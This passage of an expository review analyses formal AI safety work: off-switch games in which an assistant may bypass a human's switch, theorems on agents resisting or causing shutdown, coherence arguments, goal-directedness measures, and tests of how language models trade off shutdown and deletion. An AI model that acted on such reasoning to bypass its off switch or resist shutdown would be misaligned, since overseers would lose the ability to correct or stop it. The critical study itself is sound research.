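Garber and colleagues also prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and that the assistant never needs to wait if the human knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't. Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Because the assistant waits only with the other type, waiting tells the person which type it has, and a person who sees the whole number can use that information.

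Letting the assistant send messages can also reduce deference, but if it can report everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again.

Bypassing the switch is good for the human in all these examples, because the payoff represents everything the human wants. Garber and colleagues point out that a real payoff function may omit some of what the human wants, in which case the same behaviour could be harmful. They also say that they don't know whether their examples resemble common situations. They keep the assumption that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, which Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had already shown the original result needs. In the first numerical example, a robot that loses more than 2 points by asking would act without asking.

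### Recent theorems about corrigibility

Some recent work keeps the original mechanism. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates preferences to a robot, which estimates the human's utilities with a machine-learning model. If the human is fully rational, the robot again has no reason to disable its switch. If the human is less rational, the robot keeps the switch only if it is uncertain about those utilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to every act, but its robot still aims to satisfy human preferences. The "requires" in the title therefore applies to that kind of robot, and not to Carey's hard-coded shutdown, which doesn't depend on uncertainty.

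*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds deference into the reward, which is a weighted sum of five parts: waiting for approval, preserving the off switch, truthfulness, avoiding side effects and doing the task. The first part is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching off. Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and has weight 1, side effects have weight 21, truthfulness 22 and waiting 43. An agent that waits instead of acting gains 86 points from the first part, and the other parts can offset at most 85 of them, so an optimal agent always waits.

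This theorem assumes that an agent maximizes its reward, and shows how much weight that reward must give to deference. It doesn't explain why an agent would defer. Nayebi regards the remaining problem, estimating the five parts accurately, as ordinary machine learning. That leaves out Turner's point that a trained network may not pursue its reward at all.

The versions that allow for errors also assume more than Nayebi's abstract suggests. The abstract describes parts that a network has learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorems assume a limit on the error in every possible situation. A network that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in rare cases.

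Over many steps, the penalty for one unapproved action must outweigh everything the agent could gain later, so later rewards must count for very little. Nayebi puts the upper limit on the discount factor γ at 1/3 at best, but the stated conditions require γ to be below 1/9. This is because the safety margin for side effects is at most their weight, yet must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of more than four times that weight. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but doesn't work through the proof with clipped rewards.

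The multi-step guarantee of net human benefit has a more serious problem. The error it tolerates is proportional to g − B, where B is the highest possible task score and g is the lowest expected score while the agent behaves safely. Since g can't exceed B, the tolerated error is never above zero. Yet the abstract promises net benefit from agents with imperfectly learned rewards, which is a clear case of mathiness. The single-step guarantee does tolerate some error.

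In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published a theorem that supports the opposite conclusion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions. Five are standard conditions on preferences and planning, such as transitive preferences. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with its shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will cause one.

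Thorstad objects that a shutdown request changes what the agent should expect because, as in the off-switch game, it is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. Thorstad adds that an agent might care about respecting the request, which would make the sixth assumption false. The first reply works only if the agent cares about the possible harm and interprets the request correctly, and Carey's faulty robot doesn't do both. The second assumes that training has produced respect for requests. Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's replies therefore rest on different assumptions about what a trained system cares about, and no proof can settle which are right.

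Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on a related idea of Thornley's. The agents move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Training rewards them for being equally likely to choose a short run or a long one, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever they choose. They learned to do both almost perfectly. This result is better evidence than a theorem about optimal agents, but it only covers grids.

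Thorstad objects to how many coins the agent gives up. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 on average. It still gets a perfect score for "Usefulness", because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't what people normally mean by "usefulness".

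*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. It includes an informal theorem that developers who do this will never create a dangerous AI. The theorem assumes that they will first test a weaker system, that this system will break out of its inner container and press its shutdown button at once, and that they will then stop building stronger ones. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, which the author calls "rather strong". Stating them is still useful, because a developer could doubt or try to test each one.

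### What a developer can learn from the game

No trained system satisfies the assumptions of the off-switch game. Training doesn't give language models an explicit probability distribution over the value of each action to their users, or a rule for updating that distribution when someone tries to stop them.

The game still refutes the claim that every agent with a goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because one counterexample, even an idealized one, is enough to refute a universal claim. It also explains why a robot might defer, since an override carries information about what the human wants. In the original setting, the incentive to defer grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the human vetoes more good actions. Later researchers did robustness analysis by changing the assumptions one at a time, and found several conditions under which the incentive disappears. The mathematics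 is needed here because the verbal argument doesn't supply the 2/11 threshold or predict that a robot may defer less to a better-informed human.

But the game doesn't provide a method for training a network to have well-calibrated uncertainty about human preferences, or for measuring U and ε for a real decision. It also can't show that a model which accepts shutdown does so for this reason. Training that rewards deference and penalizes shutdown avoidance may instead produce a stable disposition to defer, a possibility that *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

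To help tell whether a model defers because it is uncertain or because it was trained to, researchers could tell it that its overseer often vetoes good actions, or give it strong evidence that its plan is right. A model that defers out of uncertainty should defer less in both cases, whereas a model with a trained disposition should defer about as often as before. A developer who wants the off switch to work even when the system thinks its overseer is mistaken needs a model with the trained disposition, and the off-switch game doesn't show how to train one.

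## Coherence theorems and the claim that capable agents maximize utility

The robot in the off-switch game maximizes expected utility, as do the agents in most of the power-seeking results. One defence of this assumption is that if no utility function fits an agent's choices, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Capable agents will avoid such trades, the argument goes, so they will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

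Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a longer one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to get a mushroom slice, pays a penny to switch to pineapple, and then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. The customer ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump. The customer's strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing every trade) is better in some respect the customer cares about and worse in none.

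The same thing can happen with quantities. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice trades fruit:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice has lost 3 apples for nothing, and no fixed exchange rate explains her trades. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and the second only if it is worth at most 2. If she traded at consistent rates, an observer could value every fruit in a common unit, such as utility.

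Yudkowsky says a large family of "coherence theorems" leads to the same conclusion, which includes the rule that agents should weight utilities by probabilities. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but a much smarter machine could still look coherent to humans because they may be unable to spot its remaining mistakes.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best-known theorem about expected utility is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. The theorem has four axioms:

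- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

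An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y)

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Suppose an agent that satisfies the axioms has three possible outcomes, and is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and a 70% chance of the best with a 30% chance of the worst. If the best has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the middle one must have utility 0.7. These utilities determine the agent's preferences among all lotteries over the three outcomes. For example, it will choose the middle outcome for certain over a coin toss between the best and the worst, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

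The theorem doesn't limit what the agent values or imply that the agent calculates utilities, and it contains nothing about trades or losses. A review posted under Yudkowsky's essay objects that critics focus on this theorem although the essay never mentions it. But in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, the philosopher behind the shutdown theorem, goes through the other theorems that people cite and argues that they don't establish the exploitation claim either.

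| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Nothing about losses |
| Cox | Beliefs that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Nothing about losses or preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | Nothing about preferences |
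| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no circumstance | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Arbital's encyclopedia page *Coherence theorems* separates theorems about dominated strategies from theorems that map coherent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure. Citing the second kind to show that incoherent agents lose money is mathiness, because those theorems don't support that claim. Yudkowsky's pizza and fruit examples involve losses, but they don't prove a general theorem.

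### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the conclusion would predict very little even if the argument for it worked. Take any system whatever and define a utility function over histories, which are complete records of what the system has observed and done:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so it maximizes U perfectly. A robot that only twitches also maximizes a function of this kind. So does the pizza customer, if the history with the wasted penny has utility 1 and every other history 0.

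The customer looks foolish only if we assume that the slice and the money are all that matter. Yudkowsky openly makes this kind of assumption in the fruit example, where Alice's trades are bad because she wants more of each fruit. The examples are persuasive because they make assumptions about the agent's values, and those assumptions do not follow from coherence alone.

Turner's power-seeking theorems require rewards that depend on the current state, whereas a utility function over histories can reward accepting shutdown as easily as resisting it. So even a proof that capable agents maximize some utility function wouldn't show that they meet the theorems' conditions.

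Expected utility theory can still be tested despite this objection. If a researcher fixes a list of outcomes in advance and watches a system choose between many gambles over them, the system's choices can violate the axioms. The theory loses its content only if the researcher is allowed to redescribe the outcomes afterwards to fit whatever the system did.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but says it overlooks a connection between goal-directedness and whether it is a good idea to model a system as a maximizer. The twitching robot's utility function is a transcript of its twitches, so it doesn't help predict them. "Win the game" is a much shorter description of a chess program and predicts a great deal of its behavior. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to make this difference precise.

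Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is still pressure towards goal-directedness, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Another defender argued that the pressure comes from training. Reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes, so a strategy that goes round in circles gets a low score and training removes it, even though some utility function over histories fits it perfectly.

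A critic replied that this argument has two parts. The first is a reason to think that outcomes are what the agent cares about, and the second is an account of what a capable agent does if they are. Developers do train systems for results, which is a plausible reason, but the first part then rests on facts about training, which no coherence theorem contains. A theorem can help with the second part. For instance, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a deterministic environment and attaches values only to its state at some final time. An agent with such values does not value a circular trip for its own sake.

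### An agent with a gap in its preferences

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness, which rules out what he calls preferential gaps. An agent with a preferential gap between two options prefers neither but isn't indifferent between them, though people often assume it must be. Adding a dollar to one option decides the matter for someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10, but it may not for someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album.

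The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A−), but has a gap between A and the album (B) and another between B and A−. It starts with A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but if it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

Unlike in the pizza money pump, nothing forces the agent to make every trade in this one. It can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it refuses A− and keeps B. It never preferred A− to B, so by its own standards it loses nothing by refusing.

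Thornley also shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work out what it will do later. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would conflict with the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would not have turned A down.

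The assumption about foresight is standard in this debate. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that the simple money-pump argument has a serious flaw, then treats the trades as one sequential decision problem. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a careful money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. Completeness is one of the four, and his arguments for the other three assume it, so Thornley's rule weakens the support for those axioms as well.

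Shah replied to Thornley with a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay for any switch between two possible worlds. If no round trip can cost it money overall, then it can't be willing to pay to go from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, and also be willing to return to the first for free. The proof takes one line, because such a trip would be a money pump. Thornley answered that this rules out cycles but doesn't establish expected utility, and that an agent with a price for every switch already has no gaps in its preferences. Shah agreed that no coherence theorem exists by Thornley's definition, but called the definition weird, since verbal summaries of theorems always leave out some conditions. That is a fair defence of loose wording in general, but a reader could reasonably doubt the completeness condition.

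Completeness also matters for safety. Thornley points out in a later comment that a useful agent must prefer some plan A+ to another plan A. If its preferences are complete and transitive and it is indifferent between A and shutdown, it must prefer A+ to shutdown. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between shutdown and either plan. Thornley hopes developers can train this kind of agent.

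### Whether training closes the gap

One commenter argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences is easy to exploit, because a trader can lead it through whatever swaps a money pump requires. This assumes that the agent accepts every swap between options it has no preference between, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule refuses some of these swaps.

A defender could also say that the rule makes the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. That is true within a single sequence of trades, where an agent that gave up A acts as if B were better than A−. But the same agent may take A− when someone offers it only B and A−, and may take B when someone offers it only A and B. A utility function over the three outcomes would have to satisfy

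u(A−) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(A) > u(A−)

which is impossible. A function over whole histories would fit, but so would one for the twitching robot.

Training poses a more serious problem for preference gaps. Developers often train language models on human feedback by fitting a model that scores each answer and then rewarding high scores. Any two scores are comparable. If A− scores 6 and B scores 5, training pushes the network towards A− every time and the gap closes, even though the gap would never have made the agent worse off in a trade.

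Whether this happens depends on what developers reward. Cullen and colleagues' grid agents learned to split their choices evenly between short and long runs. An agent that keeps doing so when the long run offers more coins has a gap produced by training. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) instead proposes penalizing violations of the axioms during training. It also warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible probabilities and utilities. If developers used such penalties, any resulting coherence would be something they had trained for, so it wouldn't show that capability requires coherence.

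Tarsney mentions a possible justification for assuming expected utility, which is that optimization would penalize sure losses and so eliminate the agents that suffer them. But he is sceptical of this argument and cites critical appraisals by Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales.

### How coherent language models are

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues used language models' choices across diverse scenarios to test whether a model's stated preferences fit a single utility function and whether the model values gambles by their expected utility. They report that models' values become more coherent as the models become more capable, which is the trend one would expect from the exploitation argument. The triviality objection doesn't apply, because a utility function over outcomes specified in advance can predict the model's choices badly.

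*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries or policies. The researchers used some of the choices to fit a utility to each outcome, then used the utilities to predict the rest. Across the 28 combinations of model and subject, the predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case. The researchers then ran behavioural experiments with the same rankings and reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. A ranking that predicts a model's questionnaire choices may therefore not predict what the model will work towards.

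Results are much less tidy when the choices concern the model itself. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) gave eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, oversight, leisure time, capability restrictions and the loss of computing hardware, and tested whether their choices changed with the stakes. Of 48 combinations of model and category, 23 showed a statistically significant relationship, but only 5 met the paper's standard for meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Those 26 aren't necessarily incoherent, because a model that refuses deletion at all the stakes tested may have a consistent threshold outside that range, or may be repeating a trained answer.

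Tests of completeness tend not to measure what the axiom requires. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the "completeness index" is the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks each question twice, with the options in a different order, and requires a definite comparison. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album could get a perfect score on both tests by always picking the album. Neither test checks whether adding a dollar to the egg changes the choice.

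A test of noisy choices comes closer. Suppose a model picks the egg with a dollar over the plain egg 95% of the time, and the plain egg over the album 50% of the time. If its choices come from one fixed score per option plus random noise of the same kind for each, they must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

P(i over k) ≥ max(P(i over j), P(j over k)), if both probabilities on the right are at least ½

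The model must then pick the egg with a dollar over the album at least 95% of the time. A model with a gap might do so only 52% of the time, which would count as a violation.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, more than noise around any single ranking can explain. This is compatible with the 94.4% accuracy. In the egg example, one ranking still predicts the more common choice wherever there is one, despite the violation. The violations are evidence that a single utility function plus noise doesn't fully describe these models. They don't prove that models have preferential gaps, because a model could also produce them by weighing different considerations in different pairs.

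These measurements can show whether a model satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but they can't refute the theorem, which is a proved statement about what follows from those axioms. They test transitivity reasonably well, but they mostly use the term "completeness" without testing for it. The exploitation argument also makes a causal claim, that capable agents become coherent because incoherence causes them losses. A rise in coherence with capability doesn't establish that cause, because a more capable model may be better at reproducing the consistent opinions in its training data, or may have had more training against a single score, without ever having lost anything in a trade.

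## Formal definitions of agency and goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour. A formal definition would be most valuable if it let developers work out which goal a system will pursue in a new setting before they test it there. Langosco's agent, for example, had learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, but this became apparent only when the researchers moved the coin.

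Most formal definitions of agency start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can explain the same object in different ways. On the physical stance, they predict what it will do from its composition and the laws of physics. On the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Physics works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. "It wants to win" is the more useful description of a neural network that plays Go or a chess program. A thermostat is on the border, since "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance helps someone predict it.

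### Comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps what it has seen and done to its next action. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually takes the best action for that goal but sometimes makes a mistake. An observer who starts with even odds and then watches a series of actions should believe

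P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of those actions averaged over all the agents the observer considers, and D is the same average over devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer considered four goals, one per balloon, and devices that react only to their last action and the cell in front of them. The table shows −ln D and −ln A, so a lower number means a better explanation.

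| What the system did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if goals can change |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

In the third row, the odds are more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The classifications are sensible, but they depend on which possibilities the observer considered. The system in the fifth row is classed as a device if agents must keep one goal, but as an agent if they can switch goals. The system that turned at walls could not be classed as an agent with the goal of avoiding them, because the listed goals involved only balloons.

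Orseau and colleagues also consider replacing both lists with every possible computer program, giving shorter programs more weight. Nobody then has to choose the goals. The new problem is that one fixed planning program can turn any goal into a device, so the device description is never longer than the agent description by more than the length of that program. The observer could penalize devices for their computing time, but if agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. The theory doesn't determine the size of that correction, which could decide borderline cases.

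### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a mechanical description. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes a utility function and constructs a policy for every level of success an agent could have at it. Each policy is as random as possible given its level of success, so it adds no further assumptions about the agent. The policy that best predicts the system's actual choices determines the score:

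score = average log-probability of the choices under that policy − their log-probability under random guessing

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each equally often, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is a policy that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is

0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a change of sign would make scores like this last one negative.

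The same formula can compare a mouse that follows the cheese with a mouse that always goes right.

| Where the cheese is | Candidate goal | Mouse that follows cheese | Mouse that always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random side | Cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Random side | Being on the right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always on the right | Cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always on the right | Being on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

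The two mice get different scores if the cheese moves around, but all four scores are equal if it is always on the right, like the coin in Langosco's training levels. In that case, a researcher can't use the scores to predict what either mouse will do when the cheese moves. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only situations in which someone has observed the system.

Somebody also has to choose which variables the goals are about. Any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, for the same reason that a utility function over histories fits the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals about other things, such as the state of the environment. They note that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. But if a system's goal involves a variable that nobody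 thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

They tried the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. In one experiment they scored optimal policies while widening the goal from one square to four. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted each policy.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
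|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the middle column falls because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, but the last figure in that column rises. The right-hand column stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behavior better. In the first row, the search should have reached about 37.8, since it could have settled on the true reward. It stopped at 34.3, which illustrates their warning that the search gives only a lower bound.

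The maximum possible score also grows with the number of decisions and options, so scores of 37.8 on this grid and 0.69 for a mouse aren't comparable. Using a score from one task to predict behaviour on another would require rescaling it first.

One of their theorems shows that if a system can affect a distant target only through certain intermediate variables, and nothing else links its decisions to the target, its score for the intermediate variables is at least as high as its score for the target. An evaluator who suspects that a system has plans for next week could therefore look for evidence in what it does to the world tomorrow. This result isn't obvious from the verbal definition, but an evaluator can use it only after recording all the intermediate variables.

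### Systems that adapt when the world changes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. It argues against definitions that consider only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

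To make this precise they use causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. They add a second node for each variable, representing the rule that determines its value. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It ends up on the square it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other one with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Its chances of getting the cheese are

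go right: 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70

go left: 0.75 · 0.1 + 0.25 · 0.9 = 0.30

An experimenter changes one rule at a time and lets the mouse learn each change. If the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The experimenter then makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depend on where it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

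Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions, which are the agents' goals, and which belong to the same agent. The proof assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set each rule at will. It therefore covers only ideal agents, and trained networks may not be ideal. The proof also excludes agents that share a goal. In the cooperative game on which the off-switch game is based, the procedure classifies the human and the robot as a single agent.

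In at least one case, however, the graphs do contribute to the argument. Earlier work had concluded that a recommender system has no incentive to change people's opinions if its reward is the number of clicks predicted from a model of their original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the developers built the model. If they fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. Only the extra nodes show this dependence, since the ordinary graph is the same whether or not the model was fitted to past clicks.

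Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent is awkward for most trained systems because it generally excludes the fixed policy that developers deploy. It counts reinforcement learning, which produces the policy, as an agent. Likewise, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it would behave as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. A language model with fixed parameters might qualify, because it can respond to a prompt that describes new consequences of its actions.

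The answer also depends on the modeller's choices. If the graph leaves out the variable an agent cares about, the procedure may label a cause of that variable as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller labels some variables as rules, even though the labels don't change the causal facts.

Kenton and colleagues' definition fits the coin game better than the others, since moving the coin changes what the agent's actions achieve. But the researchers learned the agent's response by moving the coin. The definition would let them predict behaviour only if systems that adapt to changes people have tried also adapt to untried ones. Whether they do is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

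### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its policy contains a model of its environment. The agent is given these goals as instructions, so the result doesn't address which systems have goals. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe the state completely, and that the environment's rules never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

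Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. By giving the agent different goals and watching what it does, an observer can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.8 and the agent is optimal (δ = 0), the maximum error is 0.1 for goals with 33 steps. Reducing it to 0.01 requires goals with 3,201 steps.

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a door opens 80% of the time, and the agent must commit to one of two outcomes for the next ten attempts, either that the door opens at least k times or that it opens fewer than k times. The first outcome has a 68% chance when k is 8 but only 38% when k is 9, so a competent agent will choose the first outcome when k is 8 and the second when k is 9. From these choices, the observer can infer that the door opens about 80% of the time.

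The theorem is less surprising once "contains a world model" is replaced by its definition. An agent that chooses well between such bets reveals the odds, and it could hardly choose well if its policy didn't depend on them. The formula still adds to this informal argument by specifying how accurate the model must be. Richens and colleagues state clearly that they have not shown that the agent uses this model to plan. They also prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate results may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

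They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the theorem's bound useless. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. So in this small environment, the theorem's conclusion held even though its main assumption failed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and can't observe everything, and doesn't require them to be as general.

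This result is about ability, so an observer who extracted the model could predict which plans the agent could carry out, but not what it would do if nobody gave it a goal.

### Goal-directedness scores for language models

A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

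goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. Two blocks chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 17.5 cm. If a model can identify the tallest two every time but its towers average 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.5 cm, so it scores 0.6.

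Everitt and colleagues measured each model's abilities by testing it separately on subtasks, such as estimating the height of one block. They then used the model's errors on these subtasks to simulate 10,000 attempts at the whole task. Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the model also had to build these towers while 20% of its actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

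Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted each task and subtask 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements, although they could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and may have been fully goal-directed given the uncertainty in the results. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little.

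These scores depend on how the researchers divide a task into subtasks. If coordinating several subtasks is itself a skill, a model that lacks it will appear not to be trying. Everitt and colleagues report that the effect differs from the decline in performance on longer inputs, which rules out one such explanation but not all. The models were from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out "thinking" models because these kept inventing the environment's responses.

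A goal-directedness score is useful for prediction if it helps forecast behaviour on a different task better than capability alone does. Everitt and colleagues found that the scores were relatively consistent across tasks and differed from task performance, which is encouraging. But all four tasks involve blocks, and several share subtasks, so a model that is bad at one shared step could get similar scores throughout. A stricter test would use unrelated tasks. Suppose random choices earn 10 points on a new task, and a model would earn 20 by making full use of its abilities. The prediction from capability alone is 20 points. If the model scored 0.6 on the tower task, the prediction using that score is 16, which is 0.6 of the way from 10 to 20. Researchers could make both predictions for many models and check which is usually closer to the actual result.

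*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing behaviour in new circumstances. It reports that a language-model agent behaved consistently when the researchers changed its environment without making the task harder, but capability alone would also explain this consistency. The agent was sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals, which is harder to explain by capability and suggests that its pursuit of the assigned goal was not entirely stable.

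In Everitt's tasks the model is given a goal, so even a score that passed the stricter test would predict only how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue an assigned goal, not which goals it learned in training.

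## Formal definitions of deception

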